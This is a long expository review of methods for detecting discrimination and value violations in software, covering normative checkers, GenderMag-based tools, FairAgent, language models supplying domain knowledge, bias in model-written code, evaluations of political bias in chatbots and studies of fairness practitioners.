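Compliance officers and hiring managers often know the law and customs of their field but can't read a decision tree. Criado, Ferrer and Such (2020), in *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination*, designed a tool for such users. The user lists the program's inputs and the protected characteristics and supplies a set of its decisions. For each protected characteristic, the tool generates three kinds of prohibition:

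- The program must not use the characteristic as an input.
- The other inputs must not reveal it.
- No group's chance of any outcome may fall below a set fraction of the chance for the group most likely to get it. The researchers used 0.8, after the four-fifths rule.

The user then writes exceptions. For example, a school may consider religion when hiring a teacher of religion, and a fire service may use fitness tests even though test results are related to sex. The tool checks the decisions and reports every violation that no exception covers. If a program uses or reveals a characteristic but every group's outcomes stay within the limit, the tool labels the violation inconsequential. The report also lists the exceptions, so readers can see what the user assumed.

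Criado and colleagues discuss a case much like Ana's. A company that wants to avoid hiring women with young children could reject everyone who has had a recent career break. They regard this as direct discrimination in disguise. But in their tests, the second prohibition applied only to associations of at least 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The association between gaps and sex among the 200 applicants is about 0.16 by a common version of the measure they used, so the tool would not report that gaps reveal sex. It would report the disparity under the third prohibition, because the women's selection rate is only 0.63 times the men's.

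The employer could then add an exception that allows a lower selection rate for women. The report would no longer show the violation, but Ana or a regulator could dispute the exception. The exception makes a contestable judgement visible, which the apprenticeship program's written rule does not.

However, an exception to the third prohibition has no upper limit, so the tool stops checking the exempted group's outcomes altogether. The researchers exempted age in both of their tests, so the tool would not have flagged a coding error that rejected everyone over 60. For credit, they justified the exemption by saying that people become less likely to repay as they get older, a domain assumption for which the paper gives no evidence.

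The tests used two public datasets, one on income and one on German credit applicants. The tool reported, for example, that women and Black people were much less likely than others to be classed as earning over $50,000, and that foreign workers were less likely to be rated good credit risks. The researchers seem to have treated the outcomes recorded in the data as the decisions of an imagined program. The income result therefore shows that women earned less, not that any software treated them unfairly. The researchers also chose the exceptions themselves. They had planned but not yet run studies with non-technical users, so the paper does not show that such users can write sensible exceptions.

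### Looking for values in source code

Another approach is to inspect the code before it makes any decisions. *Engineering Human Values in Software through Value Programming* (Mougouei, 2020) proposed a framework called AIR, for annotation, inspection and recommendation. It starts from application programming interfaces (APIs), ready-made functions that programmers use for tasks such as playing a video. Experts or machine learning would label each API with the human values it affects, using a list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz that includes security, pleasure and concern for all people. Any code that uses the API would inherit its labels.

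A tool would then look for "value smells", which are conditions in the code that could lead to a breach of those values, and recommend a remedy. For example, a messaging app without support for Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems, may exclude people who write in some languages. Mougouei connects this exclusion to universalism, the value of concern for everyone.

One API can serve some values and harm others. Android's accessibility service helps people with disabilities use their phones, but Mougouei cites a study in which the service left 72% of the top finance apps open to eavesdropping. Switching it off for sensitive fields makes those fields more secure but less accessible. The labels can show a developer this conflict, but not how to resolve it. Mougouei was still building a prototype and reported no evaluation.

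*A First Step Towards Detecting Values-violating Defects in Android APIs* (Li, Obie and Khalajzadeh, 2021) implements part of the idea as ten rules for six Android APIs. One rule reports a possible breach of the value of pleasure if an animation repeats forever or lasts more than two seconds. Another reports a breach of the value of self-direction if an app plays music without a way to stop it.

The researchers tested the rules on 46 apps, which one of them had labelled and another had checked. Average accuracy was 0.93, and average recall, the share of real violations that the rules found, was 0.84. But the recall average counts three of the ten rules as perfect even though the sample contained no violations for them to find, and two more rules had only one violation each to find. For the other five, average recall was 0.69, and the two rules about text messages found only half of the violations.

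The rule for universalism has a deeper problem, because it does not examine the advertisements that motivated it. Li and colleagues reasoned that advertisements may fail to represent users of different backgrounds, but the published rule checks only whether an app imports ExoPlayer, a general library for playing audio and video. When the researchers ran their rules on 10,000 apps, this one flagged 60 of 217 music apps and 11 of 156 finance apps. The difference may be mainly because music apps need to play audio. The rule agreed fairly well with the researchers' labels, with a recall of 0.82, but perhaps only because the labels reflected the same reasoning.

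Other researchers have looked for value violations in what people say about software. *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews* (Obie, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) used a language-processing program to search 22,119 reviews and found signs of perceived violations in 26.5%. *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow* (Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,000 comments on a website where programmers share code and found concerns about violations in 315. Complaints can reveal problems that no rule covers, but only after somebody has noticed and written about them.

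### Inspecting a screen on behalf of Abi

GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is a method for finding software that suits some ways of solving problems better than others. It is based on research into average differences between men and women in five areas: why people use technology, how confident they are with computers, how they feel about risk, how they gather information and how they learn. Evaluators imagine a user called Abi, who has the traits more common among women. For example, Abi reads widely before acting, while another user, Tim, follows the first promising link and turns back if it fails.

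At each step of a task, the evaluators ask whether Abi would know what to do, and whether she would then know that it had worked. If the answer is no or maybe because of one of her five traits, they record an inclusivity bug, even if the software works exactly as its designers intended. A man who solves problems as Abi does would have the same trouble, but *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025), which describes how three teams used GenderMag on AI products, explains that these count as gender bugs because the traits differ statistically between genders.

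The method's creators recommend at least three evaluators and one to two hours for a session, which usually covers one to three tasks. *AID* (Chatterjee, Guizani and colleagues, 2021) therefore automated a small part of the method. The tool considers only Abi's way of gathering information, and only on the web pages of open-source projects on GitHub. For instance, it might flag a page that doesn't explain how to report a fault, even though newcomers are expected to do so. The researchers wrote the decision rules by hand because there were too few records of GenderMag sessions to train a model.

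On 20 projects, the tool had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.69, so about three in ten of its reports were false alarms. It also found some bugs that human teams had missed. This is stronger evidence than there is for the other tools described so far, but it covers one trait on one kind of page. Researchers later extended the tool to all five traits and to online course materials. In the field study *Inclusivity Bugs in Online Courseware*, computer science teachers first used GenderMag on their own courses, and the researchers then tried a version of the tool.

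Afroz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to AID in *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag* that separates the domain knowledge from the program. They point out that each of AID's rules combined a general principle with the details of a particular kind of page, so every new trait needed new rules. Their tool reads the traits and principles from a configuration file, and a language model applies them to screenshots. It can therefore use any of eight related methods, including one for differences in income and education. That method includes an invented student called Dav and principles such as allowing for shared or unreliable devices. Under this principle, a form that loses someone's work when a session is interrupted would be a bug.

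Afroz and colleagues compared the tool with people who applied two of the methods by hand to seven products from US university courses and Indian industry. The tool's average precision was between 90% and 99%, and its average recall was between 82% and 89%. They report that an earlier system of language-model agents had a recall of 29% to 35% when compared with human evaluators on an interface with planted bugs. The new results suggest that a tool can apply well-described knowledge nearly as thoroughly as trained people do. They don't show that the knowledge is complete, because people applying a method by hand would also miss any problem it doesn't cover.

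### Missing, outdated and disputed knowledge

Each of these tools can check only what someone has described to it or recorded in data. Datta and colleagues' search comes closest to finding unsuspected problems, but someone still has to name the protected characteristic. If the apprenticeship office records sex but not parenthood, the search can't look for a proxy for being a mother. Abi and Dav likewise represent people whom researchers have already studied. The makers of the 2026 tool imagine a team in Brazil working with a method for users with attention disorders. The team adds access to medical care, which the method's Danish inventors had not considered, and only then can the tool look for related problems.

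Encoded knowledge also becomes outdated. Britain has since equalised its pension ages, so a checker that still used the old ones would flag a swimming rule that now treats men and women alike. The relation for testing US tax software had to change when lawmakers extended the tax credit in 2021. Google has moved ExoPlayer to a library with a different name, so Li and colleagues' rule would miss many newer apps. If men began to take as many career breaks as women, the arrow from sex to career gap would have to be removed. Configuration files make such changes easier, but tools don't usually warn users when a fact about society is no longer true.

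Experts can also supply the norms that a detector should question. Datta and colleagues used a public dataset that comes with rules an expert wrote in 1992 for deciding on consumer credit in Japan. One rule rejects unemployed, unmarried women. A comment in the file calls it "quite discriminatory" but adds that it seems to reflect the reality of Japan. The rule may have been accurate domain knowledge about how lenders behaved, but a detection tool that used it as a standard would approve the discrimination.

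People from different groups may also rank values differently. Krishtul and colleagues cite a survey of 193 female farmers in Bangladesh, who ranked conformity and security as most important and pleasure among the least. A tool that warns about slow animations as readily as about insecure messages would not match their priorities. Most developers have probably never asked their users to rank values, and Krishtul and colleagues note that the ranking can vary by field of use.

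Even well-informed authorities can disagree about a single case. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to decide whom to promote, but few minority candidates scored high enough, so the department promoted nobody. Some firefighters who had taken the exams sued for discrimination, and the US Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2009. Datta and colleagues ran their search on the promotion rule and found that its separate parts for lieutenants and captains were more strongly associated with race than the rule as a whole. The search could identify the source of the dispute, but the department and the court might have disagreed about whether using the exam results was appropriate.

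## Can language models supply the domain knowledge?

Language models are trained on large amounts of text about law, medicine, work and family life, so they may contain domain knowledge that nobody has written into a detection tool. An auditor of the apprenticeship program could use one for three tasks. The easiest is recalling facts, such as that mothers take more long career breaks than fathers. A harder task is identifying, without a hint, that the scoring rule relies on a doubtful assumption about what a long gap means. The third is judging whether the penalty is unfair to Ana, which people may dispute even if they agree on all the facts.

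Most of the evidence so far concerns whether language models can recall domain knowledge. A model that can recall a fact may still miss code that conflicts with it. Similarly, a person can know that fruit pickers earn most of their income in one season and still overlook the problem with a line of code that divides annual income by 12.

### What FairAgent automates

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FairAgent*, present a system for people who want to train a fair model but lack the expertise. It works as follows:

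1. The user uploads a table of data and chooses a language model to run the analysis.
2. The system calculates statistics, such as how the columns are correlated and whether values are missing more often for some groups. It also describes what each column means.
3. Drawing on these results and on knowledge of past discrimination, it suggests which columns are sensitive attributes, such as sex or race, and which column to predict. The user can accept or replace these suggestions.
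4. The system prepares the data, for example by filling in missing values.
5. It trains ordinary models, keeps the best one and measures how unfair it is. The metric is demographic parity or equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.
6. It trains a fairer model. The system suggests a metric and a method of reducing bias, but the user can choose others, and also sets the largest acceptable gap between groups. The system then adjusts the model to meet that limit with as little loss of accuracy as possible.

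Domain knowledge enters mainly in step 3. The later steps use established techniques, such as giving some training records more weight than others.

The experiments measured only the results of those later steps. Dai and colleagues tested five language models on two public datasets, one on people's incomes and one on about 27,000 US law students. They aimed for a gap of 0.05 between groups, and all 40 results fell between 0.04 and 0.06. Accuracy was 82% to 85% on the income data and about 90% on the law school data, apart from one result of 72.5%. They report no score for the suggested sensitive attributes. Both datasets are also so common in fairness research that a language model's training data probably shows which columns researchers treat as sensitive. Dai and colleagues say that FairAgent saves time and reduces the need for expertise, but they report no measurements of either.

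Suppose a hospital uploaded the records behind the US health-care algorithm, with cost as the column to predict. FairAgent could produce a model that selects equal proportions of Black and White patients. Within each group, however, the model would still rank high-cost patients above sicker patients with low costs. To prevent this, somebody would have to object to the target in step 3. The experiments show that FairAgent can automate known fairness techniques, but they give no evidence about whether the language model would raise this objection.

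### Recalling how things are connected

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) provides a better test of recall. Its method removes unwanted disparities from text that language models generate, such as invented profiles of job applicants. The method needs a causal diagram, which a language model can propose.

The researchers tested this step on 12 diagrams about topics such as hiring, lending, rental housing and benefits. They gave each model the protected characteristic and the names of the other variables. The model had to pick out the variables that the characteristic cannot affect and put the rest in causal order. Each diagram came in five versions with the names in a different order, so each model made 60 attempts.

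| Model | Attempts that matched the reference diagram exactly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 58% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% |

GPT-6 Astra's nine mismatches involved only two diagrams, and Okanović and colleagues consider all nine defensible. In five of them, the model's answer had the type of employer determining people's working hours, while the reference diagram had the reverse. The other four concerned software that removes online posts, with the author's language as the protected characteristic. In three of these, the model classified a post's content as something that language cannot affect. That is reasonable if "content" means what the author intends to say, but not if it means the words that appear. The choice matters for fairness because discrimination by language cannot operate through a variable that language cannot affect.

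The test was easier than drawing a diagram from scratch. Its template connects every earlier variable to every later one, so the models didn't have to identify which links exist. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that a language model was worse at identifying whether a link exists than at determining its direction. The models were also given all the variables. If an auditor forgot to list career gaps, the diagram would look complete without them. Ten of the test's 12 reference diagrams began as drafts made with a language model's help, which the researchers then revised, so the references may reflect some of the models' assumptions.

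*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) compared several methods with a network of causes that human experts in obstetrics had built. The language model found more of the real links than a purely statistical search, but it also proposed more spurious ones. Each spurious link gives an auditor another possible route for discrimination to rule out. Checking the model's proposals against data gave better results than either method alone.

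As with hand-made diagrams, the user still has to choose which routes are acceptable. In one of Okanović and colleagues' tests on synthetic census data, the user allowed sex to affect salary only through education. The average disparity between the sexes fell from 9.3 to about 4.2 percentage points, and the user had chosen to keep some of what remained.

### Turning tax law into tests

Language models can supply facts more easily when they have a document to read them from. *On the Potential and Limitations of Few-Shot In-Context Learning* (2023) was an early attempt to have language models translate US tax documents into metamorphic relations. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues later gave this task to one of several cooperating language-model agents, each with its own role, and had it look for a kind of error that simple relations miss.

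A simple relation is that a higher income should never lead to a lower tax. A program that wrongly taxes all income at 12% satisfies it. The agent therefore compares how fast the tax rises over different ranges of income. In 2021, the rate for a single person rose from 12% to 22% at a taxable income of $40,525. The agent might choose incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000. Between the lowest two, the tax should rise by 12% of the extra income. Between the lowest and the highest, it should rise by

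(5,525 × 0.12 + 7,475 × 0.22) / 13,000 = 17.75%

of the extra income. The faulty program gives 12% in both cases, so it fails the test.

The researchers evaluated the agents' tax software by comparing it with a reference program they had written by hand. The hardest of six tasks involved withdrawals from retirement accounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote ten programs for this task when working alone with step-by-step prompts, and the worst passed 15% of the test cases. With the agents, the worst passed 78%. The improvement came from the whole system, including an agent that interpreted the tax rules, so it doesn't show how good the generated tests were. The researchers checked only some of those tests by hand.

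This is useful evidence that models can extract facts from a text and use them. But the researchers had already chosen the three patterns to test for, and these tests, like the earlier ones on OpenTaxSolver, use the law as their standard.

### Forecasting harms

Researchers have come closer to testing whether models notice problems by asking the models to predict what could go wrong with a planned system. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) had a language model propose 138 uses of AI and classify their risk. The researchers and outside experts agreed with 90% of its classifications. They disagreed about 14 uses that the model called low-risk, because the experts thought there was too little information to tell. That kind of mistake matters in an audit because an auditor may stop investigating a use once it is labeled low-risk.

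Annotators also judged 93% of the listed risks to be correct, but they agreed only weakly with each other (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 93% figure also doesn't account for risks the model missed.

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that language models asked about AI risks often raise generic concerns, such as privacy or bias, and overlook harms specific to a field. "This program may be biased against women" is a reasonable warning about almost any hiring software, and it would count as correct for the apprenticeship program. But it would help Ana only if someone then asked how the bias might arise.

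*LITMUS* (2026) makes such forecasts easier to check. It splits a planned use of a language model into small tasks, pairs each with a type of risk from a list, and searches the scientific literature for passages about both. It then classifies each passage by whether it supports the claim that the risk is present. The results agreed well with a database of past AI incidents and with human experts who checked a random sample. The method worked for well-documented risks but performed poorly on sparsely documented ones. A search of this kind could probably find research on mothers' career breaks, but not what recruiters in one town have learned from reading local CVs.

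Asking several models, or one model several times, doesn't solve this problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates from language models playing the part of experts with those of human experts. The simulated experts disagreed less with each other than the humans did, but their estimates were less consistent. For some factors, they estimated that an AI system able to do harder tasks would help attackers less. Auditors who ask ten simulated recruiters about career gaps and get similar answers may learn little more than they would from asking one.

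### Bias in code that models write

Language models can also add their own bias. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, gave four models 343 programming tasks, such as writing a function that selects people suited to be journalists. The programs could use each person's degree subject and communication skills, but also gender, religion and other characteristics that the task did not call for. In one example, the code excluded transgender people. The researchers ran each program on invented people who differed in only one characteristic. The share of programs that treated them differently ranged from 28% for CodeLlama to 61% for GPT-3.5.

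Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. When the instructions asked GPT-3.5 to think step by step and ensure fairness, the share of biased programs rose from 61% to 73%. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with nine other models. When these models reasoned before writing code, their average rate of bias fell from 64% to 40%, but an automatic measure of code quality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59. The studies used different tasks and tests for bias, which may explain the conflict. All the models are old or fairly small, so the best models of late 2026 may do much better.

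Some of the measured bias is debatable. Rabbi and colleagues counted education and employment status as sensitive unless the task called for them, and GPT-3.5 misused these more often (in 35% and 33% of programs) than gender (21%) or race (19%). Preferring graduates for a job is less clearly unfair than preferring men. Sun and colleagues likewise treat a patient's insurance status as sensitive in their medical tasks, although some hospitals would regard it as an ordinary administrative fact.

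Like Themis, both studies' tests would miss the penalty for career gaps. *FairCoder* (2025) criticises tests that change one characteristic at a time for overlooking differences between whole groups. But the check that Sun and colleagues took from it, along with their tasks, looks only for code that adds or subtracts points for a sensitive characteristic.

Rabbi and colleagues then built a reviewer out of language models. Before any code exists, one model reads the task and sorts the available characteristics into those the task requires and those it doesn't mention, which the code must not use. Another model writes the code, the reviewer checks it for forbidden characteristics and missing required ones, and a repair model rewrites it if necessary. With GPT-3.5 in all these roles, the system reduced bias by 65% compared with the same model working alone. A score for using the right characteristics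 also rose from 76% to 84%.

In the apprenticeship program, however, career gaps are a required characteristic because the employer's rule names them, so the reviewer would accept the penalty for them. If a programmer had deliberately left the penalty out, the reviewer would report a fault and the repair model would add it. The method can catch bias that a model adds to a task, but it treats whatever the employer asks for as correct.

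### Judging contested questions

An auditor who asks whether the benefit program ought to count a partner's income is asking a partly political question. Much of the evidence on how language models handle such questions comes from tests of political bias, in which one model often grades another's answers.

AI companies run these tests on their own products. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that ranged from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The company's GPT-5 thinking model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering personal opinions, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Bias scores for the GPT-5 models were about 30% lower than for earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary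 use show signs of political bias, though it notes this is partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching one topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers to each pair were equally helpful. It rated 94% of its own answer pairs even-handed, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. On individual pairs, it agreed with GPT-5 as a grader 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

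High agreement shows that the graders are consistent, but they may all lean the same way. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three models from different companies agreed closely about how far answers leaned left or right. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, they gave a clearly left-leaning answer an average of 50, a clearly right-leaning one −62 and a balanced one 15.5. The test used only one balanced answer, which may not have been perfectly balanced.

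Graders can also disagree about what even-handedness requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 sometimes accepted these pairs as even-handed, but Claude did not. The two graders were applying different standards, so more data would not show which was right.

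Other studies give a mixed picture of models as judges:

- **Favouring their own answers.** In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a model from the company Cohere rated its own answers as even-handed more often than two other judges did, by 12.9 percentage points. It also applied the instructions about refusals back to front. Google's Gemini was slightly harder on itself than the other judges were.
- **Strictness.** For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a panel of models compared articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia made by Elon Musk's company xAI. All of them found more bias in Grokipedia, but they differed widely in how often they called an article neutral.
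- **Agreement with people.** *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a panel of three models with three human annotators on 100 answers that the models had found hard to judge. The correlation was 0.63, so the panel caught the general direction but often differed from the people on individual answers.
- **Reactions to names.** *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested whether judges favour particular countries. Hiding the countries' names barely changed the scores, and the main judge agreed reasonably well with two human annotators.

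Tests by outsiders have reached conflicting conclusions about the models' political leanings. The Washington Post published one in June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). ChatGPT frequently presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini mostly gave both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides otherwise. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the test, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

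Researchers in Sweden found less of a slant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok differed sharply on migration, crime and gender. The political middle is different in Sweden and America, so these results don't necessarily contradict the Post's.

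Forcing a choice produced much more extreme results. Researchers at the design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

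These tests measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides, which is what Anthropic tests, and still lean one way when asked a direct question. Anthropic writes that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which users saw a left-leaning slant in popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral. An agency that wanted a favourable audit might be able to get one by changing the prompt.

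A model could still set out the arguments for and against the partner rule, which an official can weigh without relying on the model's verdict. A bare answer of "fair" or "unfair" is much less useful, because another model, or the same one with different instructions, might give the opposite answer.

### When is a model's answer good enough?

The best argument for using language models is that many organisations have nobody else to ask. A small company may have no employment lawyer or sociologist, but a model can comment on a scoring rule in a minute. Its knowledge also covers many fields, whereas an expert in benefits law may know little about seasonal farm work. Models are also improving quickly, as the gap between Llama 3 8B and GPT-6 Astra suggests.

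A language model can be useful even if some of its suggestions are wrong. If it suggests checking whether claimants earn the same amount every month, an official can look at some payslips and find out that afternoon. The check takes little time and could prevent thousands of false debts.

Other answers are harder to check. An engineer who consults a model because she doesn't know the field can't easily tell a true claim from a plausible false one. Suppose the model attributes most long employment gaps in this trade to seasonal lay-offs, which affect men and women equally, when most of them actually come from looking after children. She would need local records or an experienced recruiter to find the error. Citations, like those that *LITMUS* retrieves, help when somebody has published the relevant facts, but for many workplaces nobody has.

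Language models could also collect unwritten knowledge by reading an organisation's records or interviewing its staff. This might work well, and a patient interviewer could get more out of a recruiter than a form would. But the knowledge would then come from the recruiter, and the organisation would still have to find the right people to interview.

### An experiment on unfamiliar systems

A fair test of whether a language model can detect a false assumption needs real systems whose hidden assumptions are documented but not discussed in the model's training data. A current model could easily produce an excellent critique of Robodebt's averaging rule, but its training data probably includes coverage of the Royal Commission, so this would test its memory of the scandal.

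Such cases could come from internal reviews that companies and agencies are willing to share in confidence, or from problems that came to light after the model's training ended. The researchers would turn off web search and drop any system that the model could identify by name. They would also include systems whose assumptions held up under careful checking, to see whether the model flags as many problems in them.

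The model would receive what the designers had before launch, such as the specification, the code and a description of the data. The researchers would ask it for a short list of doubtful assumptions and, for each, the evidence that would refute it. They would not mention bias or name any group. They would give the same material to people with experience in the field, to engineers without that experience, and to engineers working with the model. A fixed list of generic questions, such as whether the data represent everyone affected, would serve as a baseline. Graders would compare each list with the documented problems without knowing who or what had produced the list.

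A test of these models would also have to measure false alarms. Suppose there are 50 systems, each with one documented false assumption. A model that lists ten suspected false assumptions per system and finds 40 of the 50 documented ones has a recall of 80%, but checking its 500 suggestions at half a day each takes 250 working days. A model that lists three per system and finds 30 has a recall of 60%, but checking its suggestions takes 75 days. Some of the extra suggestions may be right but undocumented, so experts should investigate a random sample before the graders count the rest as false.

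To check whether the model missed a problem because it lacked the relevant fact, the researchers could later ask about that fact directly in a new conversation. If the model correctly answers that fruit pickers have uneven incomes but did not flag the averaging rule, more training on facts about farm work would probably not help. Better instructions might help, such as telling the model to list every group for whom each line of a formula could give a wrong result.

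Judgements of fairness have no answer key, so they would need a different test. The researchers could ask people on both sides of a dispute, such as supporters and critics of the partner rule, whether the model had stated their position as they would. Anthropic already lists stating positions in this way among its aims for Claude's answers on politics.

None of the studies described here ran such an experiment. Until somebody does, auditors can reasonably start with a model's list of doubtful assumptions, but an empty list is poor evidence that a system is sound.

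## What do experts and affected people find that tools miss?

If an experienced recruiter reads the apprenticeship rule and raises no objection, that doesn't prove the rule is sound either. People overlook problems and share their colleagues' habits of thought. Claims about human judgement therefore need the same evidence as claims about software: how many real problems people find, how many they miss, and how many of their objections are unfounded. Few studies measure any of this, and most report what people who build these systems say they need.

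### What software teams could not decide alone

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies and surveyed another 267 for an early study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). Teams often struggled to anticipate which groups to check and what kinds of unfairness to look for. Many testing methods also required each person's race or sex, but teams often had this information only for larger groups of people. The researchers recruited partly from teams whose products had already received bad press, so these difficulties may be less common elsewhere.

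Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked 11 practitioners to build a model that would help teachers in Portuguese secondary schools decide which pupils needed extra tutoring. The participants then tried two toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, while thinking aloud. Nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven tried to make their models fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address, without considering whether the remaining features might be proxies. These seven would probably have approved the apprenticeship program, because it already ignores sex.

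The toolkits also influenced what the models predicted. Both gave more support to models that sort people into classes than to models that predict a number, and five of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number switched to classes. If the pass mark is 10 out of 20, a model that predicts only "pass" or "fail" gives the same result for a pupil expected to score 10 as for one expected to score 19, while a model that predicts grades would show a teacher that the first pupil may need help. Only two participants worried about changing the problem to suit the software. Earlier interviews with 20 practitioners, described in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, had already shown a need for toolkits to support more kinds of model.

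 That 2025 survey also notes that beginners find the toolkits hard to use.

The participants recognised some gaps in their own knowledge. One, a former teacher, suspected that teachers' expectations of a pupil might depend on the parents' education. Others wanted to consult lawyers, the people who collected the data, or experts on Portuguese schools. But no such experts took part, so the study can't show whether their advice would have been right. When writing code, most participants copied examples from the toolkits' documentation, and only one tried to work out what the choice of metric or sensitive feature might imply.

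It is less clear whether toolkits encourage box-ticking. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that fairness testing has become more routine since 2023. They also cite a study in which many practitioners applied every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. This is easy with a toolkit of 70 metrics, since a few will probably make the model look fair.

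The toolkits may not be the main cause, though. Practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their work into a "check-the-box" exercise, and more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work low priority. Only two papers used controlled experiments. Interviews, the most common method, can't easily separate the effect of a toolkit from that of time pressure.

### Biased programmers or biased data?

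*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested whether biased software comes mainly from programmers' own prejudices. If it does, a company could improve its software by hiring different programmers. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them taking a university course and 60 of them freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information found in a job application. The programs then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

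The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

| What the engineers received | What happened |
|---|---|
| Representative training data | Their predictions were less biased, and they worked longer on their programs |
| Skewed training data | This was the comparison group |
| Skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | Accuracy improved, but mainly for reasons other than a fall in bias |
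| Skewed data, the reminder and a plain-language technical guide | Those who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it |

According to the trial's registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), *Biased Programmers?*, the skewed sample contained people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which biased it against women. The researchers also varied the engineers' incentives, for example by setting one of two accuracy levels that students had to reach to pass the assignment.

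Most of the bias came from the data. About a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. They could not check this well for some minorities, because only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino.

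The reminder's effect is easier to see with numbers. For a set of predictions,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance

where the variance measures how widely the errors scatter. Suppose the programs put women's scores 8 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The average squared error is 8² + 15² = 289. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 12, it drops to 8² + 12² = 208. The predictions are more accurate, but women's scores are still 8 points too low.

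Mixed teams had a different advantage. Two men's errors tended to resemble each other more than a man's and a woman's did. If two predictions each have random errors with standard deviation *σ*, and the correlation between those errors is *ρ*, their average has a standard deviation of

*σ* × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2).

If each member's error has a standard deviation (*σ*) of 10 points, the error in a pair's average has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 7.7 when the correlation is 0.2. A mixed pair can therefore do better even if neither member is less biased than anyone else. Averaging won't remove a mistake that both make, such as trusting the same skewed sample.

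The experiment supports the view of most of Holstein's interviewees that data collection is the best place to intervene. It suggests that someone who knows how a sample was gathered can contribute more than a programmer who only has good intentions. But the researchers could check predictions against real test scores. They did not ask the engineers whether an employer ought to select people by predicted maths ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about judgements such as whether to penalise career gaps.

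### What users noticed

Users can detect problems that a company's own tests have missed. In September 2020, people on Twitter noticed that the site's automatic photo previews seemed to favour white faces. They posted tall images with a white man at one end and a Black man at the other to see which face the software kept. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for racial and gender bias before launch and found no evidence of either.

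The users' tests were persuasive but unsystematic, because people mostly shared the striking results. In 2021 Twitter's researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra published a larger test. They found that the software favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points and women over men by 8. Users had also complained that it cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. The researchers found little support for this, since only about three images in a hundred for each group were cropped somewhere other than the head. It took a systematic test to show that the users' first complaint was a real problem and the second was probably a false alarm. Twitter then stopped cropping most photos automatically because it concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

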